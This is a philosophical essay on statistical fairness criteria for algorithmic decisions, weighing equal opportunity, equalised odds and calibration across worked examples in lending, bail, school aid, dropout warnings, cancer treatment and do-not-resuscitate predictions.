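In Broome's theory, fairness concerns only people who have claims. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that a claim, for Broome, is a duty owed to the person who has it. A claim should be satisfied, and it should be satisfied in proportion to its strength, but only the second requirement belongs to fairness. The lender has no duty to lend to a defaulter, so a defaulter has no claim to compare with anyone else's. A supporter of equal opportunity can adopt this part of the theory without accepting Broome's demand for equal chances between individuals, which almost no classifier meets.

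But Broome's rule of treating equal claims equally could also apply to two defaulters, if both are seen as having claims of zero strength. Fair equality of chances works this way, because it treats having no claim as one more value of J. On this reading, perfect fairness among defaulters would mean refusing them all. A lender that cannot identify them could at least make mistaken approvals at the same rate in each group, much as a lottery is the next best option when two patients need the same kidney.

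*To be fair claims have amounts and strengths* lists several philosophers, including Brad Hooker and Ben Saunders, who think Broome's theory leaves out part of fairness and want to add a non-comparative part. Adding this part would not help premise 4, because the comparative part would remain, and so would the question of whether it covers people with no claim.

Patrick Tomlin's objection in *On Fairness and Claims* (2012) is more damaging. Tomlin argues that if fairness only concerned satisfying claims people already have, nobody could have a claim to fair treatment. In one of his cases, a divorced father takes one daughter to the zoo but leaves out her younger sister. The girl next door does not go either. The father has treated his younger daughter unfairly, and if he has wronged anyone, it is her, not the neighbour's child. Tomlin says that to explain the difference, we have to suppose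 that the younger daughter has a claim the neighbour's child lacks, which could be a claim to fair treatment or to what her sister gets.

If the father had no duty to take either daughter to the zoo, the younger one can complain only because he took her sister. Defaulters could make a similar complaint. The lender owes none of them a loan, but once it lends to some, those in group a can ask why they are less likely to get one than those in group b. They applied to the same lender, so they are in the daughter's position rather than the neighbour's.

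The zoo case is different because there is nothing wrong with taking a child to the zoo, and the obvious remedy is to take the other child too. By contrast, if premise 2 is right, the lender should not lend to defaulters at all. A refused defaulter can object that the lender mistakenly approves too many defaulters in the other group, but it would be odd to demand more such mistakes in their own group.

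Another objection to premise 4 appeals to consistency. The encyclopedia connects justice with treating relevantly similar cases alike, and Hooker (2005), in *Fairness*, discusses the popular view that fairness is just the equal and impartial application of rules. According to premise 2, only the outcome affects what an applicant deserves. A defaulter in group a and a defaulter in group b are then alike in every relevant respect, so premise 2 gives the lender no reason to approve one more readily than the other. Under TPR parity, the lender openly approves group b's defaulters more readily by setting a lower cut-off for that group. It can reply that the lower cut-off is meant to benefit group b's repayers, and that it cannot tell them apart from the defaulters. That may be a good justification, but the lender needs it only if treating defaulters unequally requires justification.

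Speeding fines are a clearer example. A speeding driver has no claim to be let off. But suppose police let off half of the speeding drivers of one race with a warning and only 30% of those of another. Most people would call this racial discrimination, even though every driver who was fined deserved it. This fits the comparative view of discrimination that *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice* takes in reply to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Hooker likewise holds that we can recognise rules that discriminate by race or religion as unfair without a complete theory of fairness.

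The police example is convincing partly because the officers choose whom to let off. The complaint would be weaker if speed cameras failed more often in the areas where one race lived. It would be stronger again if the authorities knew about the faults and left them unrepaired for years. A lender's errors are usually more like the cameras' failures, but a lender that has measured its error rates knows which group benefits from them.

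A better account of desert may not settle the matter. In *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka discusses Samuel Scheffler's view that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person. Scheffler thinks this makes desert suitable for deciding on punishments but not for distributing resources, because whether one person's share is just depends partly on facts about other people. Hurka replies that desert itself has comparative aspects. If Scheffler is right, a just distribution of loans depends on more than desert, and if Hurka is right, desert may itself require a comparison with other people. The result for premise 4 is much the same either way, because we can know that a defaulter does not deserve a loan without knowing whether they can complain about how the lender treats other defaulters.

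### Sixty approved defaulters and 250

Under the lender's TPR parity rule, 60 of the 200 defaulters in group a get a loan, and so do 250 of the 500 in group b. A defaulter therefore has a 30% chance of a loan in group a and a 50% chance in group b, which may be unfair. The difference in totals is not unfair in itself, because group b has more defaulters. If the lender approved 30% of defaulters in both groups, group b would still receive 150 of these loans and group a only 60.

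Premise 4 implies that this difference does not matter at all, and that it would not matter if it were twice as large. Someone who rejects premise 4 has to say what the lender should do about it. With its current scores, it could move to equalised odds in two ways:

| Rule | TPR / FPR in group a | TPR / FPR in group b | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR parity | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 1,040 | 310 |
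| Equalised odds with fewer loans | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 910 | 210 |
| Equalised odds with more loans | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 1,040 | 350 |

The equalised-odds rule from the earlier sections is the option with fewer loans. It prevents 100 loans to defaulters but also refuses 130 more people who would repay. Those 130 people would lose loans they deserve so that people who do not deserve loans could have equal chances.

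The lender can reach the option with more loans by choosing at random between cut-offs in group a, but this would mean making worse decisions on purpose. The number of approved repayers would stay the same in each group, while 40 more defaulters in group a would get loans they don't deserve.

These options show why it is reasonable to give the defaulters' complaint less weight than the repayers'. TPR parity also has a drawback, since moving to it from the original rule gave loans to 200 more defaulters in group b. But it also gave loans to 100 more people who deserved them, whereas neither move to equalised odds gives a loan to any deserving person who had been refused one.

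This reasoning supports giving priority to repayers, which is a weaker position than premise 4. It allows the lender to leave the FPR gap open when closing it would deny loans to repayers or require deliberate mistakes, but the gap still matters. Suppose the lender could buy better data about group b that would let it approve the same 400 repayers in that group but only 150 defaulters. Both error rates would then match, and no repayer would lose a loan. According to premise 4, fairness gives the lender no reason to buy the data, because its current rule is already fair to everyone whose claims count. If the defaulters' complaint has any weight, fairness is a reason to buy it, and the lender would need to justify keeping its old score.

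## What the decision does to people: bail, school aid and medicine

Premise 1 in the argument for equal opportunity treats a loan as a benefit that is worth the same in every group. Other decisions can take away a person's freedom, give money to someone who doesn't need it, or give a patient a drug that does more harm than good. To choose a constraint, we have to ask who gains, who loses and which of them have a claim.

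### Bail

In Baumann and Heitz's bail experiment, FPR parity meant detaining 30% of non-reoffenders of each race, instead of 35% of black non-reoffenders and 21% of white ones. Accuracy barely fell, but the change affects many people who deserve release. ProPublica counted 1,795 black and 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest. At these rates, FPR parity would spare about 90 of the black defendants from detention and detain about 134 more of the white ones, so the judge would wrongly detain about 44 more people. Baumann and Heitz also allow partial compliance, measured by the ratio between the two groups' rates, as in the four-fifths rule. The ratio of the original rates is 0.6.

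Reoffenders in detention might object that Baumann and Heitz leave them out of the comparison. *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* recounts that the complaint against COMPAS covered both false positives and false negatives. A black reoffender could ask why white reoffenders more often get a low score. On these data, FPR parity probably helps black reoffenders too. A higher cut-off for black defendants releases more reoffenders as well as more non-reoffenders, and a lower one for white defendants detains more of both. Ignoring reoffenders matters more when closing the gap in one error rate widens the gap in the other, as it did for the lender's defaulters under TPR parity.

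The victims of later crimes could also object. Baumann and Heitz measure benefit only for defendants. They use accuracy to represent public safety, the judge's goal, so a crime counts as much as a wrongful detention, whoever suffers it. Equal error rates among reoffenders would not solve this. COMPAS gave low scores to 28% of black reoffenders and 48% of white ones, but because more black defendants reoffended, those scores went to roughly 530 black and 460 white people. A neighbourhood's risk depends on how many reoffenders the judge releases into it, which neither error rate measures.

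### School aid

In Loi and colleagues' school-aid example, a city pays cash to keep children in school and uses a model to predict who would otherwise leave early. Y=1 means that the child would leave without the payment, and D=1 means that the city pays. Loi and colleagues assume that the just result is to pay for every child who would leave and no others, and that the money is worth the same to every recipient. Their principle then requires equalised odds, meaning that payment rates are equal across races among children who would leave and also, as with the lender's defaulters, among those who would stay anyway.

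Loi and colleagues admit that this can look wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 black children and 200 of 1,000 white children would leave school without aid. In each group, the city pays for 80% of those who would leave and 20% of those who would stay. Then 73% of the black recipients needed the money, compared with 50% of the white recipients. Among children who got nothing, 14% of the black children and 6% of the white children will leave school. The city seems to favour white children, although it treats children with the same need alike.

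Baumann and Heitz's extended principle would overturn the requirement for children who would stay if the city declared that only children who would leave have a relevant claim. Equalised odds would then reduce to TPR parity. The city could not defend that declaration by saying that the money makes no difference to the other children, since any family can use cash. It would have to argue that the scheme exists to keep children in school, so a child who would stay anyway has no claim on it.

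That argument is stronger here than for bail, because a child who misses out on an undeserved payment loses much less than a defendant who goes to jail. But suppose the city mistakenly paid 30% of the white children who would stay, instead of 20%. TPR parity would still hold, but the city would make 80 more payments to white children who did not need them. With a fixed budget, it would have to cut other spending, perhaps by paying for fewer children who would leave. Those children could object to the waste. Their objection would be just as strong if the 80 payments had gone to black children who did not need them, so it supports a low FPR rather than an equal one.

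The case for an equal false positive rate has to rest on race itself. If a city knew that its mistakes sent far more public money to white families, it would have trouble calling the disparity irrelevant. Police who let off speeding drivers of one race more often would have the same trouble.

The constraint changes if the school gives out a label instead of money. Twice a year, Wisconsin's public schools receive a list that marks each student green, yellow or red according to their predicted risk of dropping out. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), students who had founded their school's first Black Student Union explained why such labels hurt. Nearly three-quarters of the system's high-risk predictions were wrong. False alarms were 42 percentage points more common for black students than for white ones, and 18 points more common for Hispanic students, according to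 Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*.

A student who would graduate anyway has no claim to the city's cash but does have a claim not to be falsely labelled high-risk, which might lower teachers' expectations. If Y=1 means dropping out and D=1 means a high-risk label, fairness to these students requires FPR parity. TPR parity matters only if the label brings help to students who would drop out, because otherwise they lose nothing when they are not labelled. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2025) found that the state's early warning system sorts students accurately by risk. But in PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System*, the reporter described Berkeley research that found no improvement in graduation among students labelled high-risk. Feathers also said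 that the state had deliberately set the system to accept more false alarms, which makes sense only if finding a future dropout does some good.

### Loans that harm the borrower

A loan can also harm a borrower who defaults, leaving them in debt and less able to borrow again. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, illustrate this with values of +10 for a borrower who repays, −5 for one who defaults, −1 for a refused applicant who would have repaid and 0 for a refused applicant who would have defaulted.

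With these values, group a's defaulters now have the stronger complaint about the lender's original rule, because they more often get a loan that harms them. The rule gives loans to 30% of defaulters in group a and 10% in group b, so their average benefits are −1.5 and −0.5. TPR parity raises the FPR in group b to 50% and lowers its defaulters' average benefit to −2.5, so the greater harm then falls on the group that equal opportunity was supposed to help.

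This makes it harder to leave defaulters out. Someone with no claim to a loan can still have a claim to protection from harm. If groups must share that harm equally, the lender needs FPR parity as well as TPR parity, which together make up equalised odds. A defender of equal opportunity could reply that defaulters applied for their loans and accepted the risk, but that reply is weaker when the lender has a score that predicts default and the applicant does not.

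Hertweck and colleagues nevertheless suppose that the people consulted decide that only repayers have a claim, so their measure of fairness leaves out the −5. They calculate the average benefit to repaying men and to repaying women, and score a rule by the lower of the two. The score reaches its maximum of 10 when every repayer gets a loan, however many defaulters also get one, so only the bank's interest in avoiding losses protects defaulters. In their test on German credit data, most of the rules that offered the best trade-offs between fairness and profit would have lost the bank money.

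Whether equal opportunity helps a group overall depends on how much harm a default does. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018), which Hardt co-wrote, measured the effect on borrowers' credit scores. It assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points, defaulting removes 150 and being refused changes nothing. The table applies both sets of values to everyone in the lender's group b.

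| Rule | Repayers / defaulters approved in group b | Average benefit, Hertweck and colleagues' values | Average change in credit score, Liu and colleagues' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 / 50 | 2.55 | +15 |
| FPR parity | 350 / 150 | 2.60 | +3.75 |
| TPR parity | 400 / 250 | 2.65 | −7.5 |

The two measures rank the rules in opposite orders. A loan is worth taking for anyone with more than a 31% chance of repaying under Hertweck and colleagues' values, but the chance must be above 67% under Liu and colleagues' values. Lowering the cut-off therefore soon brings in people whom a loan is likely to harm, if Liu and colleagues' values are right. Neither set of values comes from measuring borrowers' welfare, so a regulator would need better evidence before deciding that equal opportunity helps group b.

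Equalised odds does not prevent the harm either. The version with more loans gives group b the results in the TPR parity row, where its average credit score falls, and the version with fewer loans gives it the results in the FPR parity row. Within each version, defaulters in both groups have the same chance of getting a harmful loan, but that chance is 50% in the version with more loans and 30% in the version with fewer.

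Liu and colleagues call a fall in a group's average score "active harm". They prove that equal approval rates and equal TPRs can each raise a group's average, lower it or leave it unchanged. In their simulation with the 2003 credit data for black and white people, equal TPRs never caused active harm. Equal approval rates harmed black people when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. A bank that loses more from defaults starts with a stricter cut-off, so it can lower the cut-off further before its lending reduces the group's average score.

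Equal approval rates also work badly in a mortgage example from *When fairness metrics fail* (2024). A bank approves 80% of applicants in each group, but when default is counted as a harm, the protected group is worse off, and approving fewer of its members would raise its average benefit. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) points out that equal approval rates follow from assuming every loan is worth 1 to its recipient, which is false when default harms the borrower.

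The assumption of equal worth can fail among repayers too. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues that refusing a poor applicant who would repay does more harm than refusing a rich one, because an extra dollar matters more to someone with less money. If one group is poorer, refusals therefore harm its repayers more, even when both groups have the same true positive rate.

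### A drug that helps some patients and harms others

A loan applicant usually wants a high credit score even if it is inaccurate, but a patient choosing a treatment usually wants an accurate prediction. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call predictions "polar" when one end of the scale is always better for the person concerned. Bail and lending decisions are polar in this sense, though lending fits less well when the loan ends in default. Some medical decisions are polar too, such as allocating scarce organs, which patients want, or ordering quarantine, which they want to avoid. When patient and doctor both want the best treatment, Paulus and Kent think concerns about fairness between groups do not arise, although biased data can still lead to worse decisions for one group.

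Baumann and colleagues describe a case in which equalising decisions would hurt patients. A new drug cures cancer but gives some people serious side effects. Y=1 means that the patient would have no side effects, and D=1 means that the hospital gives the drug. They measure each result in years of healthy life lost over the following year:

| | No side effects (Y=1) | Side effects (Y=0) |
|---|---|---|
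| Treated | 0 | −0.8 |
| Not treated | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A patient with probability p of avoiding side effects has an expected payoff of −0.8(1−p) with the drug and −0.4 without it. The drug is therefore worth taking only if p is above one half. The hospital uses the same cut-off, but its reason is the cost of treatment. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects, so the hospital treats fewer of them.

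Baumann and colleagues assume that everyone has an equal claim to health, including people who would react badly to the drug. With no justifier, the usual method recommends independence, meaning equal treatment rates. To comply, the hospital could treat additional minority patients, all with a p below one half. Someone with a p of 0.3, for example, would expect −0.56 with the drug instead of −0.4 without it. The hospital could instead withhold the drug from majority patients who would probably benefit. Doing some of each would make both groups worse off.

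None of the other standard criteria fits either. The average result for a group is

−0.4 + 0.4 × (share treated without side effects − share treated with side effects)

In terms of error rates, the bracket is p × TPR − (1−p) × FPR, where p is now the group's base rate. Suppose 60% of majority patients and 40% of minority patients would avoid side effects. In each group, the hospital treats 80% of the patients who would avoid them and 20% of the rest. Equalised odds holds, but the majority averages −0.24 and the minority −0.32. TPR parity leaves out the harm from side effects, and FPR parity leaves out the cures. Sufficiency compares patients who received the same decision, so it does not account for how many received the drug.

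Baumann and colleagues propose comparing the groups' health instead of the decisions they receive, and making the worse-off group's average health as high as possible. The hospital's original rule already does this, because it gives every patient the option that is better for them on the available predictions. Only better predictions or a better drug could improve the minority's average. If the hospital raised its cut-off to 0.7 to save money, however, the decision would become polar for patients scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, who would want the drug and be refused it. They could then ask whether the savings fell more heavily on one group.

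### Orders not to resuscitate

Patients in the cancer example may want different decisions, but they all want to be healthy, whereas patients at the end of life can want different things. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) discusses systems that would predict whether a patient who can no longer communicate would want a do-not-resuscitate order. No hospital uses one yet. Such systems are appealing because relatives often guess wrong, with accuracy rarely above 68%.

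Let Y=1 mean that the patient would want the order and D=1 that the system recommends it. Everyone has the same kind of claim, to have their wishes followed, so premise 4 gives no reason to leave anyone out. Patients who want the order benefit if the system recommends it, and the others benefit if it does not. Fair equality of chances therefore requires equalised odds if patients with the same wishes stand to gain or lose equally, whichever group they belong to.

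Ahmad objects that equalised odds treats the two errors as equally serious. A false positive can lead doctors to let someone die who wanted to live. After a false negative, doctors or relatives can still review the decision, though the patient may be resuscitated against their wishes first. Ahmad recommends training the system with a heavier penalty for false positives, so that fairness means avoiding harm rather than just matching error rates.

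A heavier penalty cannot replace equal rates, because it affects how many wrongful recommendations the system makes and not who receives them. Suppose one system makes ten wrongful recommendations, all for patients of one race, and another makes fourteen, split evenly between two races of equal size. If both make the same number of errors of the other kind, the first system scores better however heavy the penalty is. But equal rates are not enough either. A system that wrongly recommended the order for 20% of patients in every group would satisfy FPR parity and still be terrible. The greater seriousness of false positives is a reason to reduce them first and to tolerate a smaller gap in FPR than in TPR, but not to drop the TPR condition.

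Equal recommendation rates would be a poor substitute, because forcing the rates to match could override what patients want. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have these orders, which Ahmad attributes to historical mistrust of medicine and cultural differences. Ahmad nevertheless suggests that audits might look for a gap of less than 5% in outcomes between groups, which could penalise a system for following patients' wishes accurately.

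The result of an audit can also depend on which decision it examines. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* argues that medical algorithms usually only advise a clinician, so fairness should be judged by the clinician's final decision. Ahmad wants clinicians to review every recommendation. If they caught most false positives for white patients but a smaller share for black patients, the algorithm's recommendations could satisfy equalised odds while the clinicians' final decisions did not.

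The table sets out which constraint fits each case.

| Case | What D=1 means | Who has a claim | Main harm from errors | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Detention | Defendants who would not reoffend | Wrongful detention | FPR parity, or equalised odds if unequal release of reoffenders also matters |
| School aid | Cash payment | Children who would leave school | Leaving school for lack of money | TPR parity, or equalised odds if unequal undeserved payments also matter |
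| Dropout warning | High-risk label | Students who would graduate, and those who would drop out if the label brings help | False label or missed help | FPR parity, with TPR parity added if the label brings help |
| Loan that harms defaulters | Loan | Repayers to the loan, defaulters to protection from harm | Refusal of a repayer, debt for a defaulter | Equalised odds |
| Cancer drug | Treatment | All patients equally | Untreated cancer or side effects | None of the standard criteria; compare average health |
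| End-of-life care | Recommendation not to resuscitate | All patients, to have their wishes followed | Death against the patient's wishes, or unwanted resuscitation | Equalised odds, with more weight on false positives |

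## Whether unequal error rates are unfair at all

Premise 3 in the argument for equal opportunity requires that, among people with equally strong claims, each group has the same expected benefit. For a yes-or-no decision whose benefit is the same for everyone, that means equal error rates. Several philosophers and computer scientists deny that unequal error rates are unfair. If they are right about both false positive and false negative rates, fairness requires neither equalised odds nor equal opportunity. If they are right only about false positive rates, fairness could still require equal opportunity.

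Most of these critics write about bail and call detention the positive decision, so their arguments against equal false positive rates are arguments against what the lender would call TPR parity.

### One cut-off, two sets of error rates

Suppose the lender can only distinguish strong files from weak ones. In both groups, 90% of applicants with strong files would repay, and 40% of those with weak files would. A default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender's cut-off is a 75% chance of repayment. It approves every strong file and refuses every weak one.

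| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files, all approved | 800 (720 repay) | 200 (180 repay) |
| Weak files, all refused | 200 (80 would repay) | 800 (320 would repay) |
| TPR | 720 of 800, or 90% | 180 of 500, or 36% |
| FPR | 80 of 200, or 40% | 20 of 500, or 4% |

The base rates are 80% and 50%, as before. The lender never looks at anyone's group, and its decisions satisfy sufficiency exactly. But repayers are two and a half times as likely to get a loan in group a as in group b, and defaulters are ten times as likely.

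Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use it to argue against every criterion that compares error rates. They judge discrimination at the margin, meaning the cut-off, so in their view a lender discriminates if it accepts a riskier applicant from one group while refusing a safer one from another. Error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off, so they vary with how risk is spread within each group. A group's base rate is the average of its members' true probabilities, so groups with different base rates must have different spreads of risk.

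To equalise true positive rates by lending more, this lender would have to approve 675 of the 800 weak applicants in group b, and 405 of those borrowers would default. It would still refuse all 200 weak applicants in group a. Any of them could complain that most people in group b with the same 40% chance of repaying got a loan.

Corbett-Davies and Goel think a single cut-off is usually better for everyone. If preventing a violent crime does b units of good and detaining someone does c units of harm, a judge should detain a defendant whose probability of committing such a crime is above c/b. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the cut-off at 25%. On the Broward County data, the best way to equalise the detention rates of people who would not reoffend is to use 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper swaps these figures by mistake,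 as its discussion of who faces the stricter standard shows.) Judges would then detain some white defendants even though this does more harm than good. They would also release some black defendants whose detention would do more good than harm, and if most violent crime happens within communities, black residents would suffer most of the resulting crime.

This calculation assumes that an error does the same harm in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different cut-offs could be right if, for example, detention did more damage to black communities, but the reason would then be the harm done by errors rather than their rate.

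Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute Hardt and colleagues' argument that equalising error rates gives decision-makers an incentive to collect better data on badly predicted groups. In Broward County, the model was no worse at predicting for black defendants. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the error rates by making the predictions for black defendants worse. They gave a mix of low-risk and high-risk black defendants the group's average score, which reduced the 76% to 57%, barely better than chance.

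Error rates also do not measure a group's welfare. Suppose prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly against low-risk black people whom judges then release. The prosecutions harm the black community but lower its rate of wrongful detention, because they add people who were not detained to the denominator. On ProPublica's figures, about 1,640 extra arrests of black people who got low scores and did not reoffend would have brought the black false positive rate down to the white one.

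All of this applies to both of the lender's error rates, so it counts against equal opportunity as well as equalised odds. But infra-marginality shows only that a single cut-off and equal error rates conflict, not which of them fairness requires. In the example, 64% of group b's repayers have weak files, compared with 10% of group a's. Group b's repayers could object that a common standard is of little use to them when the lender's files don't show their reliability.

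Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves give an example in which a common standard is unfair. A bank that wants to avoid black borrowers could judge applicants only by postcode and ignore their income and credit history. If black and white people in the same area default equally often, the bank's scores are calibrated and it can apply one cut-off to everybody. The lender's table would look the same whether it had no better information or had ignored it.

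### Filbert's grade

The philosopher Robert Long argues more directly against judging fairness by error rates in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020). In his example, a teacher grades two discussion sections with the same rubric. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. Of the papers that deserve an A, two of 20 in section 1 (10%) and four of 10 in section 2 (40%) therefore get a B.

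Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that he would have got the same grade in section 1, since the teacher would have applied the same rubric to the same paper. Long generalises this into an argument:

1. A higher error rate in one group does not give its members a reason to wish they belonged to the other.
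2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of procedural unfairness because of it.
3. If nobody can complain, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

It follows that unequal error rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair. To support the first premise, Long supposes that the teacher graded section 1 slightly more harshly, giving 12 Bs, three of them undeserved. Section 1's error rate would be 15%, still far below section 2's 40%, but Filbert would have a reason to prefer section 2.

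Filbert deserved an A, so his complaint is about the true positive rate, and Long's argument is directed at equal opportunity. Long says that similar arguments apply to the false positive rate.

The teacher's Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but 18 of 20 As are correct in section 1, compared with 6 of 10 in section 2. Loi and colleagues remove this flaw in a larger version, with 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students, where each grade is equally reliable in both groups. Yet almost all the Buddhist students' papers that deserved an A got a B, while almost none of the Muslim students' did.

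Long's first premise may not hold if the teacher grades by format. Suppose the teacher never looks at religion and gives an A to any paper in the standard essay format, which 300 of the 303 Muslim students use but only three of the Buddhist students do. A Buddhist student who wrote an excellent paper in another format would still have got a B as a Muslim if the paper had stayed the same. But if the Muslim students all learned the format at a school that few Buddhists attend, a Muslim upbringing would probably have changed the paper too, which gives the student good reason to wish for one.

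The first premise is therefore true if we imagine changing only the person's group, but may be false if we also change the circumstances that usually go with it. The difference is hard to see in Long's example, because being in section 2 has no effect on how a student writes. But race can affect where people live, what they earn and how often the police stop them.

Long's other main argument is that if unequal error rates were unfair, fairness would always give us some reason to adjust the cut-offs, and sometimes it clearly does not. Suppose a city used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants got higher-risk scores more often than white defendants did. To equalise the rates, the city would have to make it harder for black people to get the money, or easier for white people.

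Equal opportunity leaves out the people in this comparison, who do not need the help. But TPR parity still requires the same kind of adjustment, because the gap runs the same way among people who were rearrested. The result is awkward but not obviously absurd, because a white person who will be rearrested without help needs the money as much as a black person who will and, without the adjustment, is less likely to get it.

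Long also explains why equal error rates seem fair. Suppose the organisers of a caving trip know which 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but have only 120 places. A fair lottery would exclude 20% of the men and 20% of the women. Long suspects that this is why people call equal error rates "equality of opportunity". But a lender doesn't know who would repay, so it can't hold a lottery among repayers.

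Long accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. If a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further detention may do more damage there, which could justify a more lenient cut-off.

### Coins and rooms

Long and the infra-marginality example both rely on unequal base rates. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) shows that the problem also arises when base rates are equal. In his example, everyone gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts heads for anyone whose coin has a chance of heads above 0.5. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm ignores the rooms.

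| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a chance of 0.75, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with a chance of 0.6, 10 with 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct predictions among them (TPR) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions among the others (FPR) | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that come true | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

Hedden considers 11 statistical criteria, and this algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. Since he regards the algorithm as perfectly fair, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness and that violating them is not even slightly unfair. The algorithm's TPR and FPR both differ between the rooms, so it violates not only equalised odds but also equal opportunity, which drops the condition on FPR. Its predictive values also differ, although its scores are calibrated.

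Hedden's example also works without coins. He imagines an algorithm that predicts default from people's real characteristics, with perfectly calibrated scores, and a random process that then sends those people to the two rooms. Error rates could differ between the rooms in the same way, and nobody would have grounds to complain about which room they were in.

Supporters of fair equality of chances can agree with Hedden about the rooms, because their principle covers only socially salient groups, and groups defined by room, like those defined by birthday, are not salient. Hedden concedes that rooms are not a basis of historical oppression and do not affect how anyone behaves, but replies that one counterexample is enough. That is true for a criterion that applies to every possible grouping, but to refute one that applies only to race, sex and similar traits, he would need an example with such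 groups, and the verdict would then be less obvious.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Lazar and Stone hold that past injustice can give us reasons to care about a model's unequal performance that would not apply in every possible world. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owner could improve its predictions for that group without making those for others unreasonably worse. This would cover the model of a lender that could easily collect better data on group b, but not Hedden's algorithm, which nobody can improve.

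Hedden's conclusion is also about predictions rather than decisions. He suggests that when fair predictions have unjust effects, the remedy may be to use different cut-offs for different groups. Equal opportunity usually works this way, leaving the score alone and changing the cut-offs. Hedden's argument therefore doesn't rule out equal opportunity as a policy, but he gives no reason to think the right cut-offs are those that equalise TPRs.

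### Real chances and missing information

In 2023 the philosopher David Grant defended equalised odds against Hedden by changing what counts as an error. Normally, a prediction counts as an error if it turns out false. For Grant, it is an error if it misclassifies whether the person qualified at the time of the decision. For decisions about risk, qualifying depends on the person's objective chance of doing something, such as reoffending, not on what they later do or on anyone's estimate of that chance. A person with a 0.6 coin is more likely than not to get heads, even if it lands tails. Hedden's algorithm classifies every coin correctly by this standard, so both error rates are zero in both rooms.

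The lender example shows how much this change matters. Suppose everyone with a weak file has a 40% chance of repaying, because repayment depends on future events such as layoffs. Then everyone with a strong file meets the 75% standard, nobody with a weak file does, and the lender makes no errors. Now suppose instead that repayment is already settled by facts the lender cannot see. Of the people with weak files, 40% are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default. The lender now refuses 320 qualified people in group b and 80 in group a, so the TPRs of 36% and 90% are a real disparity. The lender satisfies Grant's version of equalised odds in the first case and violates it in the second, although the counts are the same in both.

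No audit of decisions and outcomes could distinguish these cases. Grant accepts that decision-makers cannot always know whether their procedures are fair. This is a serious drawback, because part of the appeal of error rates is that anyone with the data can check them.

The revised criterion does explain why group b's repayers might have a complaint. Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay have trouble proving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem, which Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". For example, living in a poor neighbourhood counts against a reliable borrower as much as an unreliable one. A single cut-off treats equal evidence equally, but it doesn't help people who deserve a loan and lack the evidence to show it.

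Grant defends both halves of equalised odds, but evidentiary unfairness supports TPR parity more strongly than FPR parity. The files also make 40% of group a's defaulters look creditworthy, compared with 4% of group b's. A repayer with a weak file is asking the lender to recognise that they will repay. A defaulter in group b who complains of a weak file is asking for the same chance as group a's defaulters to be mistaken for a repayer, which is harder to defend.

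### Predicting people from other people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's verdict about coins but deny that it applies to most predictions about people. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't repeatedly release the same defendant, so a tool like COMPAS has to rely on what similar defendants did.

They think this difference matters morally. Suppose one car insurer sets a driver's premium using only that driver's record, while another uses data on other people of the same age and sex. The second insurer charges the driver for what other people did. Many philosophers think people have a right to be treated as individuals, and that judging them by others' behaviour violates this right. The right is not absolute. In one example, an emergency doctor may use statistics about a patient's race if this makes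 the patient more likely to survive.

Viganò and colleagues then argue that predictions based on other people need a justification, usually that they do enough good overall. But a large benefit may not make a prediction fair if one group bears most of the harm from misclassification. Fairness may also require each group's share of the harm to be proportionate, and equalised odds could ensure this. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion does so, only that Hedden's coin example gives no reason to rule any of them out.

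Hedden's second example gives a reason to doubt even that modest conclusion. In it, the algorithm predicts real behaviour from any characteristics one likes, so it could learn from other people's data, as COMPAS does. Yet randomly assigning people to rooms still seems to give nobody grounds for complaint. It is also unclear why equal error rates would make up for failing to treat people as individuals, since the lender treats no applicant in either group as an individual.

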